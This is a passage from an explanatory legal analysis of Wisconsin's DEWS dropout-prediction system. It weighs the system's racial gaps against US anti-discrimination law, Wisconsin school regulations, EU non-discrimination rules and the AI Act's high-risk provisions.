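But recalibrating by race means using race in the calculation, which is risky under a ban on intentional discrimination, so the department's complaint about the effects test is fair on this point. Avoiding race may not remove the risk either. EducationCounsel reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department objected to a medical school's use of hardship measures such as parental income, calling them a "racial proxy" adopted to increase diversity. A state that directed help to poor schools to narrow a racial gap might face a similar objection. The courts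 have not settled the question. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which critics had called a proxy for racial balancing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Wisconsin also has its own law against discrimination in public schools. Its regulations define discrimination to include practices that perpetuate the effects of past discrimination. That definition might cover a model trained on unequal discipline records, even if race were not an input.

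In the EU, using race as an input would probably count as direct discrimination, which the 2000 directive allows only in narrow circumstances. The new permission to process ethnicity data would not help, because it covers testing for bias, not predicting who will graduate. The AI Act's high-risk list does not name dropout prediction, but DEWS would probably fall under the high-risk rules if its purpose were to steer students' learning or decide which courses they could take. A school that repurposed an ordinary risk score for either use could itself take on a provider's duties.

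If those duties applied, Wisconsin's clearest failure would be telling school staff and students so little about the system. Under the British duty, the state would have to explain what it did after its own analysis found the racial gaps in 2021, since it kept using DEWS for two more years.
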